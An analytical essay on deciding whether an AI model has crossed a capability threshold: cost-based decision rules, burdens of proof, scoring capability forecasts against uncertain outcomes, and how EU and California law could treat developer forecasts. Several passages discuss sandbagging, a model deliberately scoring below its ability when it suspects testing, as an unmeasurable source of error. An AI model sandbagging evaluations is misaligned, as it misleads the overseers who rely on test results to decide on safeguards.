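While the verdict is undetermined, the developer still has to either apply the safeguards or leave them off. Let p now be the probability that the model has crossed, $c_s$ the cost of needless safeguards, and $c_m$ the cost of a missed crossing. If the developer applies the safeguards, it wastes $c_s$ with probability 1 − p. If it doesn't, it causes a loss of $c_m$ with probability p. Safeguards are the cheaper choice on average when $p\,c_m > (1-p)\,c_s$, which rearranges to

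$$p > \frac{c_s}{c_s + c_m}$$

If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as needless safeguards, the cut-off for using safeguards is a 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, chance of a crossing. The invented model's chance is 29%, well above the cut-off, so the developer should treat it as having crossed. The developer could leave the safeguards off at 20 passes, where the chance is 8%, but not at 21, where it is 13%.

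Doctors make the same calculation. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor has a 10% risk cut-off and, in effect, considers a missed cancer nine times worse than a needless biopsy. Officials who can't quantify the harm of a catastrophe might find it easier to decide how many models, at most, they would burden with safeguards to catch one that had crossed the threshold.

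People deciding whether to apply safeguards don't need to agree on exactly how much worse a missed crossing is than needless safeguards. If there is a 29% chance that the model crossed the threshold, safeguards are worthwhile when a missed crossing is more than about 2.5 times as bad. Someone who puts the ratio at 4 and someone who puts it at 40 would both apply them.

Every confidence level implies a ratio between how bad the two possible mistakes are, even if nobody chose that ratio deliberately. Clearing a model only with 95% confidence makes sense if a missed crossing is 19 times as bad as needless safeguards. Simple acceptance weights the two mistakes equally, and the 99.9% standard for speeding implies that a wrongful ticket is 999 times as bad as letting a speeding driver go. Vickers and colleagues note that statistical significance isn't central to such decisions. Someone rushing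 home should take the bus route that averages 30 minutes over the one that averages 35, even if the difference isn't significant.

The loss from a missed crossing includes only the harm that the safeguards would have prevented. If they would prevent half the harm, a ratio of 9 becomes 4.5 and the cut-off rises to 18%. A developer pays for much of the safeguards but would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it might set the ratio at 1, which would clear the invented model. Someone other than the developer should therefore set the ratio before the test.

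### Who bears the doubt

A policy can also assign the burden of proof. Under "crossed unless ruled out", the safeguards apply until the developer shows that the model is below the threshold. Under "not crossed unless shown", they stay off until someone shows that it is not. With 95% confidence required in each case, the rules treat the 50-task test as follows:

| Rule | Passes that clear the model | Passes that count as a crossing | Verdict on 23 passes |
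|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 0 to 24 | 25 to 50 | Not crossed |
| Guard band on each side | 0 to 19 | 31 to 50 | Undetermined |
| Crossed unless ruled out | 0 to 19 | 20 to 50 | Crossed |
| Not crossed unless shown | 0 to 30 | 31 to 50 | Not crossed |
| Cost rule, ratio of 9 | 0 to 20 | 21 to 50 | Crossed |

The best argument for "crossed unless ruled out" is that the developer controls the evidence. It has the model, chooses the tests and can pay for more tasks, and this rule gives it a reason to test well. Under the opposite rule, it would benefit from weak tests. A model with a true pass rate of 60% has about a 45% chance of scoring high enough to prove a crossing on 50 tasks, but only about a 17% chance on 10 tasks, where it would need 8 passes. Weak elicitation and sandbagging also lower scores, so a low score is a poor reason to give the developer the benefit of the doubt.

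Under Anthropic's rule for Opus 4, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say on whether a model was "sufficiently below" the threshold. "Sufficiently" implies a safety margin of unstated size.

The case for "not crossed unless shown" is strongest when deciding that a model crossed the threshold would have drastic consequences. Safeguards can block legitimate researchers, and a forced pause could put a company out of business. People generally expect the state to prove its case before imposing such measures, just as it must prove that a driver was speeding before it fines them. The stricter rule, which presumes a crossing unless the developer can rule it out, also has a practical problem. Once models pass nearly every available test, no developer can rule out a crossing, so the rule no longer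 separates dangerous models from safe ones.

A policy can set a different burden of proof for each measure. Suppose unnecessary filters do a ninth as much harm as a missed crossing, and an unnecessary pause in development does as much harm as one. The cost rule then sets a cut-off of 10% for filters and 50% for a pause. The invented model, with a 29% probability of having crossed the threshold, would get filters but no pause. Reversible measures that do little harm can therefore start on weaker evidence than more harmful ones.

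### What a guard band for sampling error leaves out

All of these bands come from the standard error, so they cover only chance variation in the choice of tasks and in the model's answers. OIML assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for every significant systematic error it knows about. Testers of AI models usually can't make these corrections, because they don't know how large the elicitation gap is or whether the model held back.

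These errors only lower scores, so an allowance for them should apply only to clearing a model. If the allowance is 8 percentage points, a model must pass 15 or fewer of the 50 tasks to be cleared, instead of 19 or fewer, while the mark for declaring a crossing stays at 31. More tasks don't shrink the allowance, so even on 1,200 tasks the model would have to score below about 40% to be cleared. Leaked answers or cheating would call for an allowance in the other direction.

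The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, asks developers for such an allowance. Their safety margin must account for under-elicitation, improvements in capability after the assessment, and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, but developers must describe theirs in a report to the EU's AI Office.

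The accuracy of past evaluations is probably the best basis for a margin of error. A developer could compare each earlier model's score at release with the best score anyone later got from it. If it had 19 such gaps, and the new model's gap were equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, the new gap would have a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding all the others. Adding the largest past gap to the new model's score would then give an upper bound with 95% coverage. But AISI found that newer models gain more from large token budgets, so past gaps may understate the new one.

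Bova and colleagues' formula for missed crossings gives another way to calculate an allowance. At a sensitivity of 2, tests have a 5% chance of underestimating a model by more than 1.5 units of severity, so the allowance could be 1.5 units. However, they acknowledge that the sensitivity of real tests will usually be difficult to work out.

Chemists measure this kind of error directly. In the growth hormone example, the laboratory added a known amount of the hormone to ten clean samples, measured them, and concluded that its method had no significant systematic error. Experiments with password-locked models are the closest equivalent in AI, because the researchers know how much ability they hid.

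There is hardly any record of sandbagging to work from. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the error that sandbagging causes in capability claims as unmeasurable. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* adds that if a model uses the same strategy whenever it suspects it is being tested, combining many tests gives much less information than their number suggests.

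Testers can still use a rough probability of sandbagging in the cost rule. If the model scores 46% on 1,200 tasks, sampling error alone gives a 0.3% chance that it crossed the threshold, but a 10% chance that it is deliberately scoring 10 points below its ability raises this to just over 10%. With a cut-off of 10%, the verdict depends almost entirely on the probability of sandbagging, which nobody can measure well. The safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* avoids this problem by using controls that don't depend on the capability measurement, such as checks on the code an agent actually writes.

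### Verdicts for safeguards and verdicts for forecasts

Precaution makes sense for safeguards because wrongly assuming that a model is below the threshold can do more harm than wrongly assuming that it is above. But someone marking a forecast wants to find out whether the forecaster was right, and a precautionary verdict biases the answer.

Suppose 100 models each have a 29% chance of having crossed a capability threshold. Under a 10% cut-off, their developers should treat all 100 as having crossed, though only about 29 have. A forecaster who gave each model a 29% chance was right. If a judge used the developers' safeguard decisions as the outcomes, all 100 would count as crossings and the forecasts would look much too low. If the judge instead used the rule "not crossed unless shown", none would count as crossings and the forecasts would look too high.

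Using the same verdict to decide on safeguards and to score forecasts would also discourage caution. If a developer had forecast a 20% chance that its model would cross the threshold, applying safeguards when the evidence was unclear would hurt its own forecasting record. For example, OpenAI's precautionary High label for GPT-5.3-Codex shouldn't count against anyone who forecast that the model would fall short of that threshold.

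The verdict should also not depend on the forecast. Before the test, the flat prior gives the invented model a 50% chance of having crossed the threshold. If the developer's 20% forecast replaces that prior, with the probability spread evenly on each side of the threshold, the chance after 23 passes is about 9% instead of 29%. That is below the 10% cut-off, so the model would be cleared because of its developer's low forecast. The forecast would also look better than it would if judged by the test alone.

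A verdict used to score a forecast should therefore rest on evidence independent of the forecast, use the elicitation standard the forecast named, and leave out any margin for caution. For the invented model, this gives a 29% chance that it crossed the threshold, rather than a yes or no. A developer could instead forecast its own safeguard decision ("we will probably treat the next model as High"). Such a forecast has a clear outcome and helps with planning, but the developer controls whether it comes true.

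## Scoring a forecast when the outcome is uncertain

Suppose better tests later show that the invented model crossed its 50% threshold. The developer had given this a 20% chance. The crossing is mild evidence against the developer's forecast, since a rival who had said 60% gave it three times the probability. It doesn't refute the forecast, because something with a 20% chance happens one time in five.

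A single crossing would refute a yes-or-no commitment, such as "our next model will stay below the threshold", and would come close to refuting a forecast of 1%. Showing that someone's 20% forecasts are too low takes a record of many forecasts. If 20 independent forecasts of 20% are right, there should be four crossings on average, and the chance of eight or more is

$$\sum_{k=8}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{20-k}\approx 0.03$$

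Eight crossings would therefore be a good reason to doubt the forecasts. So would none at all, which has a chance of about 1%.

Few developers train 20 frontier models, so such a record would probably have to combine several companies or several thresholds. The forecasts might also all rely on the same trend. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the number of crossings rises from 1.8 to 3.9. Eight crossings would then be only about one standard deviation above the expected four, and a single mistake shared by the forecasts could explain them.

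### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Suppose 20 of 100 models cross a threshold. One forecaster gives every model a 20% chance. Another gives 20 models an 80% chance and the other 80 a 5% chance, and 16 models in the first group and 4 in the second cross. Both forecasters are calibrated, but only the second one's forecasts help people decide which models to prepare for.

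The Brier score measures both qualities together. It is the squared error of a probability:

$$B=(f-y)^2$$

Here f is the forecast, and y is 1 if the model crossed and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 if the model crossed and 0.04 if it didn't, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. In the example, the forecaster who says 20% every time averages 0.16, and the one who tells the models apart averages 0.07.

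The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but states f, the score they expect is

$$p(1-f)^2+(1-p)f^2=(f-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on what they state, so the total is smallest when f equals p. Some reasonable-looking rules don't reward forecasters most for stating what they believe. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting website, gives the example of scoring people by the probability they gave to whatever happened. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes an event has a 20% chance would average 0.68 points by saying 20% and 0.80 by saying zero. Bröcker and Smith (2006) show in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts* that only proper scores evaluate probability forecasts consistently.

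### When the verdict may be wrong

All of this assumes someone knows whether each model crossed. Suppose instead that testers declare a crossing for 5% of the models that haven't crossed (the false-alarm rate) and fail to declare one for 30% of the models that have (the miss rate). If 20% of models cross, testers will declare a crossing for 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 18% of all models. So if forecasters correctly give each of twenty models a 20% chance of crossing, an average of 4 will cross, but testers will declare an average of 3.6 crossings.

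Weather forecasts also have to be scored against uncertain outcomes. A tornado in empty country may go unseen, and the records then count it as no tornado. Even so, studies of forecasts have rarely dealt with errors in the observations, according to *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (Bessac and Naveau, 2021). One exception is *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (2017), in which Ferro points out that a proper scoring rule favors good forecasts of the *observation*, which may be worse forecasts of what actually happened.

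With the invented error rates, a model that has a 60% chance of crossing the threshold has a 44% chance of being declared to have crossed it. If judges score forecasts against the verdicts, someone who correctly says 60% averages 0.272, and someone who says 44% gets a better (lower) average of 0.246. If judges scored against the truth, the forecaster who said 60% would do better, averaging 0.240 to the other's 0.266.

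Ferro also warns that changes in the quality of observations can hide changes in the quality of forecasts. Suppose testers improve and their miss rate falls from 30% to 10%. A forecaster who keeps correctly saying 20% would see their average score worsen from 0.148 to 0.172, even though their forecasts are as good as before.

#### Correcting the score

Ferro's solution is a score that uses only the observation but has the same average as a score based on the truth. For a yes-or-no outcome the derivation is short. Let v be 1 if testers declare a crossing and 0 if they don't, and let a be the false-alarm rate and m the miss rate. The average of v is 1 − m for models that crossed and a for models that didn't. One formula covers both cases:

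$$\text{average of } v = a+(1-a-m)\,y$$

Solving for y gives the corrected outcome:

$$\hat y=\frac{v-a}{1-a-m}$$

With the invented rates, this is 0.95/0.65 ≈ 1.46 when a crossing is declared and −0.05/0.65 ≈ −0.08 when no crossing is declared. A real outcome can only be 0 or 1, but these values average exactly 1 over models that crossed and 0 over models that didn't.

The corrected outcome can't simply replace y in the squared error, because squaring it would bring the bias back. But since y is only ever 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the Brier score can also be written without squaring y:

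$$(f-y)^2=f^2+(1-2f)\,y$$

This version is a straight line in y, so if the corrected outcome is right on average, the score is too. A 20% forecast now scores 0.04 + 0.6 × 1.46 ≈ 0.917 after a declared crossing and 0.04 − 0.6 × 0.08 ≈ −0.006 after none. For a model that really crossed, the average is

$$0.7\times0.917+0.3\times(-0.006)\approx0.64$$

and for a model that didn't, it is

$$0.05\times0.917+0.95\times(-0.006)\approx0.04$$

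These are the scores the forecast would get if everyone knew the truth.

One corrected score is weak evidence of how good a forecast was, and a score of −0.006 is better than a perfect forecaster could get on a known outcome. The correction also adds noise. For correct forecasts of 20%, the standard deviation of a single score rises from 0.24 to about 0.35, so a judge needs about 2.2 times as many forecasts for the same precision. As the two error rates approach a total of 100%, the verdict gives less and less information about the truth, so the denominator approaches zero and the noise grows without limit.

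### When nobody knows the miss rate

Making the correction requires knowing the miss rate, which depends on the unknown elicitation gap. Suppose that, over a long record, testers declare that 18% of models crossed the threshold, and their false-alarm rate is known to be 5%.

| Actual miss rate | True share of models that crossed | Declared crossings expected from 20 correct forecasts of 20% |
|---|---|---|
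| 10% | 15% | 4.4 |
| 30% | 20% | 3.6 |
| 50% | 29% | 2.8 |
| 70% | 52% | 2.0 |

The same record could mean that forecasts of 20% were a little too high or far too low. More forecasts wouldn't show which, because weak elicitation would affect them all in the same direction.

The miss rate also rises if the decision rule requires strong proof of a crossing. It could even depend on the forecast, because a developer that forecast 5% may expect to find nothing and test less thoroughly than one that forecast 50%. Applying one average miss rate to both would then make the forecast of the developer that tested less thoroughly look better than it should.

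#### Scoring against a probability

A judge who can't settle whether the model crossed can use the probability that it did. For the invented model this was 29%, allowing only for chance in the 50 tasks. The expected Brier score of the developer's 20% forecast is then

$$0.29\times0.64+0.71\times0.04\approx0.214$$

A rival who had forecast 40% would score 0.218. Under the Brier score, the lower of two forecasts does better whenever the probability of a crossing is below their midpoint, here 30%. The developer therefore wins narrowly, and a slightly different reading of the evidence would reverse the result.

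This method doesn't require knowing a miss rate, but it depends on the judge's starting assumption. If the judge began at 50% and the test was almost worthless, the judge's probability would stay near 50% and the best-scoring forecast would be 50%, whatever the developer knew. Weather researchers had tried replacing yes-or-no observations with probabilities before Ferro's paper. In simulations, this made forecasts look less well calibrated than ignoring observation error did, and Ferro judged the existing methods unsatisfactory.

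#### Reporting the range

A judge can also report both possible scores, which are 0.04 and 0.64 for the developer's forecast. This requires no assumptions, but it doesn't settle whether a single forecast was good.

Ranges are more useful over a record of many forecasts, where they show how much the unclear cases matter. Suppose a forecaster gave each of 20 models a 20% chance of crossing a threshold, and three clearly crossed, twelve clearly did not, and five remain in doubt. The average score is 0.13 if none of the doubtful models crossed and 0.28 if all of them did. The forecaster may have done much better than someone who always says 50%, or slightly worse. If only one case were in doubt, the range would be 0.03 wide.

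#### Leaving the forecast unresolved

Forecasting platforms often don't score forecasts when the outcome is unclear. Metaculus resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when the state of the world is too uncertain. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question's wording is not, or when events have overturned one of the question's assumptions. Forecasts go unscored in both cases. A model that passes 23 of 50 tasks would be a case for "Ambiguous". A threshold that doesn't specify the number of attempts would be a case for annulment if the answer depended on that number.

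Cancelling an ambiguous question is meant to be fair to forecasters. If two people read the question carefully and reach different reasonable interpretations, one of them would otherwise get a bad score through no fault of their own. But the option to cancel also gives a losing forecaster a motive to look for ambiguity. In *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a discussion on the prediction market Manifold, one participant says that traders should ask about unclear wording before they bet, and that complaining afterwards "is no good". A compromise suggested in the same discussion is to resolve the question to a probability.

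Leaving out unclear cases can also bias a record. Suppose four of 20 models crossed a threshold, but three did so too narrowly for testers to tell. Testers were also unsure about four of the 16 models that didn't cross. Leaving out these seven cases would give a record of one crossing in 13, or about 8%, and correct forecasts of 20% would look too high. Metaculus warns about a related fault, in which a question has a clear way to resolve Yes but none to resolve No. Many thresholds could have this fault if developers can demonstrate a crossing but can never rule one out.

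A developer could also name an independent judge when it makes its forecast. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a cultured animal product for less than $100 by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling regularly, and an arbiter had to settle the bet. Metaculus appoints arbiters in advance for its most important questions, in groups it calls Resolution Councils.

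### Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour horizon

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report on its software tasks by 31 December. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. By 5 March, almost ten months before the deadline, Cotra (2026) had called her software forecasts "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

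The leading estimate in March was about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The 12-hour estimate was half her median and below her 20th percentile, so it didn't contradict the forecast. Her argument was about the ten months still to come. The table shows where ten more months of steady growth would lead from each of three starting points.

| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
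|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (lower limit) | 14 hours | 30 hours | 38 hours |
| 12 hours (main estimate) | 32 hours | 68 hours | 87 hours |
| 66 hours (upper limit) | 178 hours | 373 hours | 478 hours |

Only the lowest starting point combined with the slowest growth ends below 24 hours. The growth rate therefore matters as much as the February estimate, and that estimate is little evidence of the rate. Cotra had started from a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released ten weeks before Opus 4.6. Over those ten weeks, a doubling time of seven months would have raised the horizon to about 6.4 hours, and one of 3.5 months to about 8.2 hours. Both figures are well within the interval for Opus 4.6, so measurement error could explain the jump to 12 hours even if the trend had not changed.

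Cotra also looked at results on individual tasks. METR estimated that 19 of its tasks would take people more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least once in six attempts, and four of them every time. This makes a horizon near the bottom of the interval harder to believe, though only five of the 19 had measured human times. She also mentioned AI agents that had written a C compiler and ported a large game, work that would take a person weeks or months. But those projects had unusually precise specifications, which METR's tasks lack.

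The strongest reason for calling the forecast too low rests on evidence that was available when Cotra made it. She had used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, based on the trend since 2019. In footnotes to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she calculates that the faster trend since 2024 pointed to about 43 hours by the end of the year, and that the trend in 2025 alone pointed to 54. Both are above her 80th percentile. She writes that she had taken the faster trend seriously in January, so her median, and especially her 80th percentile, should have been higher then.

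This was a fault in how Cotra made the forecast, and would have been one even if progress had stopped in March. She was therefore right to revise the forecast, but in March it was too early to say that it had turned out wrong. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. In June, METR thought its results for Claude Mythos 5 were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. If the trend means a doubling every four months from 12 hours in February, the horizon would have reached Cotra's original median by June, with half the year left.

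#### How to score it

Cotra's percentiles imply an 80% chance that the horizon passes 15 hours, a 50% chance that it passes 24 and a 20% chance that it passes 40. A judge can average the Brier scores for these three predictions. The average is 0.11 if the horizon ends up between 15 and 40 hours, and 0.31 if it ends up outside that range. If Opus 4.6 had still held the record in December, its interval would have included values below, within and above that range, so a judge could not have told whether the forecast was too high, good or too low.

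A judge using these cut-offs only needs to know which of them the horizon has passed. Once it has clearly passed 40 hours, it doesn't matter whether it is 50 or 500. But two of the three cut-offs are above 16 hours, where METR considered its measurements unreliable. When about a dozen METR staff answered similar questions about the end of 2026, they gave, on average, only about a 60% chance of getting an unambiguous answer.

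#### Whether new tasks can settle an old forecast

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks, so it measures horizons on a different mix of tasks from the one Cotra had in January. Metaculus may annul a question when an assumption behind it is overturned, for example because a source changed its methods. But it also distinguishes questions about what a source will publish from questions about the truth, where the source is only a convenient approximation. If the forecast was about the number METR would report, results on the new tasks can settle it. Cotra's forecast was partly of each kind. She was forecasting the longest reported horizon, but her 80th percentile was a guess about the real horizon if METR couldn't measure it accurately. She also acknowledged that METR would have to write new tasks, but didn't say how to allow for them.

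Changing the tasks can change a model's estimated time horizon substantially. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5, but fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. If another change raised a model's estimate by 55%, a horizon of 24 hours on the new tasks would have been about 15.5 hours on the old ones. That is the difference between Cotra's median and her 20th percentile. Testing the same older models on both sets helps to connect them, but the estimates for these four models changed by different amounts and in different directions, so no single conversion factor would work.

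A large enough result would settle the question despite these doubts. Even if the human working times were too long by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, a horizon of 92 hours or more would still be at least 40 hours after the correction, which would show that the January forecast was too low. A horizon of 30 hours would not settle whether it was.

The time one person needs may also be a poor measure of difficulty for very long tasks. Cotra's example is counting the mentions of a horse in *Anna Karenina*, which might take one person ten hours but takes a team of 300 about a minute. METR chose tasks that are hard to divide in this way, but most projects lasting months can be split up. Cotra reports a colleague's suggestion that the time a large team needs may be a better measure. The two measures agree on short tasks, so nobody had to choose between them in January, but on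 tasks of 100 hours the choice could change whether a forecast is judged correct.

Another of Cotra's forecasts would be even harder to score. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of the year, and in March she still thought 10% was about right. Her test was whether the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose no more than a quarter of its speed. No company is going to try this. Unless the answer is obvious, somebody will have to judge what would have happened, and the forecast will score 0.01 if they decide the company would have failed the test or 0.81 if they decide it would have passed.

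### When the choice of measure decides the verdict

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons based on benchmarks with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. He converts scores on ECI, Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, into horizons like METR's, using the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

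Cotra's forecast used a 50% success rate, so it can't be compared directly with these numbers. If success falls with task length as gradually as it did for Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was about ten times its 80% horizon, the benchmark figure converts to roughly 270 hours and OpenAI's internal figure to roughly 2 hours. A forecast of 24 hours was therefore much too low by the benchmark and much too high by OpenAI's internal measure. Correcting for false alarms and misses can't reconcile the two figures, because they measure different things.

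Both could be accurate. METR describes its tasks as self-contained and well specified, while most real work relies on earlier conversations and familiarity with existing code. It has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. It also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of economically valuable work, and a factor of 133 is about two orders of magnitude.

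Naam's ratios also depend on his choices. When he compares estimates for the same model, OpenAI's ratio falls from 133 to 33 and Google's from 177 to 41. Critics have objected that ECI may be the wrong index, that Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data, may be far ahead of both companies, and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. If 15% of tasks at every length were impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach an 80% success rate. If more than 20% were impossible, no model could reach 80% at any length.

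Weather researchers face the same problem when they check a seasonal forecast, because they can compare it with readings from individual weather stations or with a reanalysis, which is a computer reconstruction of past weather. Ramon and co-authors, including Ferro, measured the error that comes from choosing between such references arbitrarily, and warned against doing so. Choosing the reference after seeing the results can be even worse, because the judge then knows which reference favors which forecaster.

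Cotra named METR's tasks in advance, so Naam's figures don't count against her forecast, though they are evidence against the view that a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours meant an AI could do a day's ordinary research work unsupervised. Naam makes the same complaint about *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, whose projected horizons he puts at more than 110 times the internal figures from either company. Whether those projections have proved wrong depends on which kind of task they refer to.

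## What a law could fairly hold a developer to

Nobody could fine Cotra for a forecast that turned out too low. A developer that gives its forecast to a regulator faces more legal risk, but none of the main rules now in force in the European Union or California makes an inaccurate capability forecast an offence by itself.

### What the rules require now

The EU's AI Act most directly requires a prediction about computation. The Act as amended to 27 July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, still presumes that a model has high impact capabilities above 10^25 operations. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the Commission had not committed to updating this figure, although tens of models would probably pass it within months.

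The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The Commission's guidelines on these duties (European Commission, 2025) tell developers to estimate the computation before the main pretraining run starts and, if the estimate falls short, to keep checking. Under the guidelines, only amounts of computation trigger the duty to notify until the Commission adopts other benchmarks. A developer that expects an exceptionally strong model from 9 × 10^24 operations therefore doesn't have to notify the Commission, though the Commission could still designate the model on its own initiative.

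A developer can use capability forecasts to contest the classification. When it notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model does not or will not match the most advanced models, and the guidelines tell it to include actual or forecast benchmark results. The developer carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument but the supporting information later proves substantially incorrect, the developer must notify again and may lose the exemption.

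The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only for intentional or negligent conduct, which includes supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". A developer that hid an unfavorable scaling analysis could presumably be fined for this, but a careful forecast of a 20% chance of crossing a threshold is hard to call incorrect just because the model then crossed it. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent the first formal requests three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

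The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice requires a company that signs to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. The company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The Code attaches no penalty to a wrong estimate and treats information about future developments as "subject to change".

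The Code sets stricter requirements for tests. Elicitation must be at least state of the art and reduce the risk of sandbagging. It must also match what relevant misusers could do and the tools the model will have in ordinary use. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate time for an evaluation of most risks.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how a company carries out its own safety framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). An analysis by the California State Assembly notes an exemption for statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances". A company must meet both conditions, so sincerity doesn't excuse a careless claim. A forecast of test scores might not count as a statement about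 catastrophic risk, and an honest and sensible forecast is exempt even if it turns out wrong. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million, reduced from $10 million while the California Legislature was considering the bill.

### Outcome, method or honesty

A law that went further could judge a forecast by whether it came true, whether the developer made it sensibly, or whether it matched what the developer believed. In each of the following invented cases, the developer publishes a 20% forecast.

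| What the developer's files show | Did the model cross? | Accurate outcome? | Reasonable method? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reached 20% from scaling analyses and past errors | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Staff reached 60%, and managers published 20% | No | Yes | No | No |
| Managers reused last year's figure and believed it | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Staff reached 20% from scaling analyses and past errors | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell | Yes | Yes |

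Judging developers by outcomes would punish the careful developer in the first row and clear the dishonest one in the second. If a law fined every developer who gave less than a 50% chance to a crossing that then happened, it would fine about four in every 20 developers who correctly forecast 20%. An outcome standard is fair for a flat promise to stay below the threshold, and it could be fair for a long record of forecasts. It is useless in the last row, which covers the invented model with 23 passes.

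Under a standard that covers how a forecast was made, a court can find fault without waiting for the result. Cotra's January forecast had a weakness that could have been found this way, because the faster trend she already knew about pointed above her 80th percentile. But courts usually judge professionals against the normal practice of their profession, and frontier capability forecasting has hardly any established practice. Many of the people who could testify about good practice work for the developers. Judges who know that a model crossed the threshold may also think the forecast more careless than they would have beforehand. Developers could reduce that bias by filing their reasoning with the regulator before training.

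Honesty is the easiest of the three to judge, because it mostly requires comparing documents. For example, Anthropic said that its research had not doubled in speed, and it was more definite about this in the public version of its August report than in the private one. A court could decide whether that difference matters without knowing how much the research had actually sped up.

An honesty standard is not enough on its own, because a company can satisfy it by not finding out the truth or by saying nothing. A commenter in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a discussion on LessWrong, raises the second problem with California's ban, objecting that silence about catastrophic risk is probably safer for a company than any statement.

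A fair law would therefore have to require the developer to provide the forecast and a written account of how it was made. The law could then punish dishonesty and clear negligence, and judge by outcomes only promises and long records of forecasts.

### The American safe harbor for company forecasts

American securities law has a similar problem with forecasts of sales and profits. If shareholders can sue whenever results disappoint, companies have a good reason to publish no forecasts. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 therefore created a safe harbor, a set of conditions under which a forward-looking statement can't lead to liability in a private lawsuit. A company is protected if it labels the statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could make the results differ. It is also protected if the shareholder can't prove that whoever made or approved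 the statement actually knew it was false or misleading.

Suppose a company forecasts sales of $500 million and sells $400 million. A warning that its largest customer might leave probably counts as meaningful, but a general remark that the future is uncertain doesn't. The equivalent for the invented 20% forecast would be to name what is most likely to push the model past 50%, such as an unexpectedly good round of reinforcement learning.

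A 1979 Securities and Exchange Commission rule protects forecasts in official filings unless the company made them without a reasonable basis or in bad faith. California's exemption is closer to this rule than to the 1995 law.

The analogy is useful for its central idea, that an honest forecaster shouldn't be held liable for bad luck, but it fails in several ways. A company's audited accounts report its sales a few months later, so everyone learns how far off the forecast was. No such record ever shows a model's true capability, and the developer usually runs the test that comes closest to measuring it.

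The people at risk also differ from shareholders, who choose to invest, can read the warnings and can spread their money over many companies. Someone harmed by a cyberattack did none of this. Several American appeals courts have read the two protections as alternatives, so good enough warnings can protect even a forecast the company knew to be false. A law about catastrophic risk should not copy that reading, because a warning in a developer's filing does not help the people harmed.

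Nor should it copy the provision that the safe harbor creates no duty to update a forecast. If a developer learns halfway through training that a crossing is now likely, that news is worth more to a regulator than the original forecast. The EU's guidelines are better here, since a developer that won an exemption must notify the Commission when the facts change substantially. (The 1995 law also denies its protection to initial public offerings, where investors usually have little history to check a forecast against. A new frontier model is in much the same position.)

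### What a developer gains from testing badly

Suppose a law fines a developer €10 million if it forecast less than a 50% chance that its model would cross a capability threshold and a test then shows a crossing. The law doesn't penalize forecasts that were too high. The developer runs the test itself. The model's true success rate is 60%, and at least 31 passes out of 50 count as showing a crossing.

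| How the developer tests | Chance that the test shows a crossing | Average fine |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, full effort | 45% | €4.5 million |
| 10 tasks, full effort (8 passes needed) | 17% | €1.7 million |
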